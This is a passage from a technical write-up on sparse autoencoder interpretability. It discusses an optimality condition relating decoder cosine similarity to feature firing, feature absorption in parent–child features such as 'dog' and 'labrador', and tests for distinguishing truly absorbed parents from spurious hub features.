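A theory from June 2026 connects decoder cosines to firing patterns more generally. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to its activations can lower the training loss. The analysis assumes a penalty on the sum of activations and ignores the encoder's limitations. For two features i and j, where j is sometimes off, the condition amounts to

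lowest f_j ≤ (1 − cos(d_i, d_j)) × average f_j ≤ highest f_j

The lowest and highest values of f_j are those on inputs where feature i is off, and the average is over all inputs.

Let i be a "dog" feature and j a "labrador" feature that fires only when "dog" does. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is zero, so the lowest and highest values are both zero. The middle term must then be zero too, which requires a cosine of 1. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain this pair unless the two features have identical directions. Absorption is one way to satisfy the condition. If "dog" stops firing on labradors, "labrador" fires while "dog" is off, and the condition allows any cosine from 0 to 1. Splitting "dog" into separate breeds also satisfies it.

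Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among about 14 million pairs from 3,700 features, but the test is easy to pass. A feature that fires on 0.3% of tokens with a strength of 5 has an average activation of 0.015, so a single token on which it fires at that strength without the other feature satisfies the upper limit. Most of the parent–child pairs that Peng and colleagues found from firing patterns would also pass, because a parent had to fire on only about 70% of the child's inputs.

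But some pairs violated the condition when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on code, and these pairs tended to be hierarchical. On French text, for instance, a feature for French loan words fired almost everywhere, including every time a certain grammatical feature did. Whether two features look like parent and child can therefore depend on the text used to compare them.

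In theory, two features that never fire together can have a high cosine similarity in an optimal dictionary, so a lack of shared inputs doesn't prove that a hub's decoder match is spurious.

### Telling a real parent from a spurious hub

The most obvious test for a spurious hub is whether it fires on the same inputs as its neighbours. This works for many broad features, but it cannot distinguish a fully absorbed parent from a spurious hub, because the parent does not fire on the inputs where its child fires.

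Partial absorption is easier to recognise. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy models, the parent's strength varied from input to input. Its feature fired at 1.00 when the parent was present alone, but at only 0.22 when the child was also present and both had a strength of 1. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its feature did not fire. A parent feature whose activation drops sharply whenever one neighbour fires is therefore a good candidate for absorption, since a spurious hub would not be expected to show this pattern.

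When a parent feature is completely silent, one can check whether the model's activations still contain its direction by multiplying the child's activation by its cosine with the parent. For "short", this contribution, measured along the probe, was about as large as the general feature's usual contribution. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.1 to a spurious hub would have to fire ten times as strongly as the hub usually does to match the hub's own contribution. The comparison also needs unrelated inputs as a control. If a common direction is responsible, the activations will contain just as much of it on those inputs, whereas an absorbed property should be stronger on the child's inputs.

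The encoder weights provide a check that needs no text. In the proof, the parent's encoder is p − δq and the child's is q, so their cosine is −0.71 under full absorption, while the cosine of their decoder directions is +0.71. The −δq term stops the parent from activating when the child is active. A spurious hub need not have this pattern with its neighbours. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry might help to detect absorption, but they warn that it could have other causes and did not test it as a detector.

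The forum post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes switching off a feature in one SAE and recording which features change in a second SAE. Switching off "short" should affect everything that switching off "starts with S" affects, plus something specific to "short". This method avoids decoder cosines, but it fails if the second SAE has absorbed the same feature, so the two SAEs should have different starting values. It also compares the lists of effects by cosine similarity, so those lists could have hubs of their own if some features in the second SAE respond to almost any change.

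The strongest evidence would come from extending the control for "short" to a sample of a hub's neighbours. A researcher would switch off each neighbour on the inputs that activate it and measure whether the model loses the property that the hub detects, then repeat the test after removing the hub's direction from the neighbour. If the model loses the property only in the first test, the neighbour had absorbed it. If the model loses the property in neither test, the neighbour was probably close to the hub for some other reason, and a correction that separates them would do no harm. This method requires knowing what the hub detects and having a task on which the model uses that property, which is easy for first letters but much harder for most features in a large dictionary.
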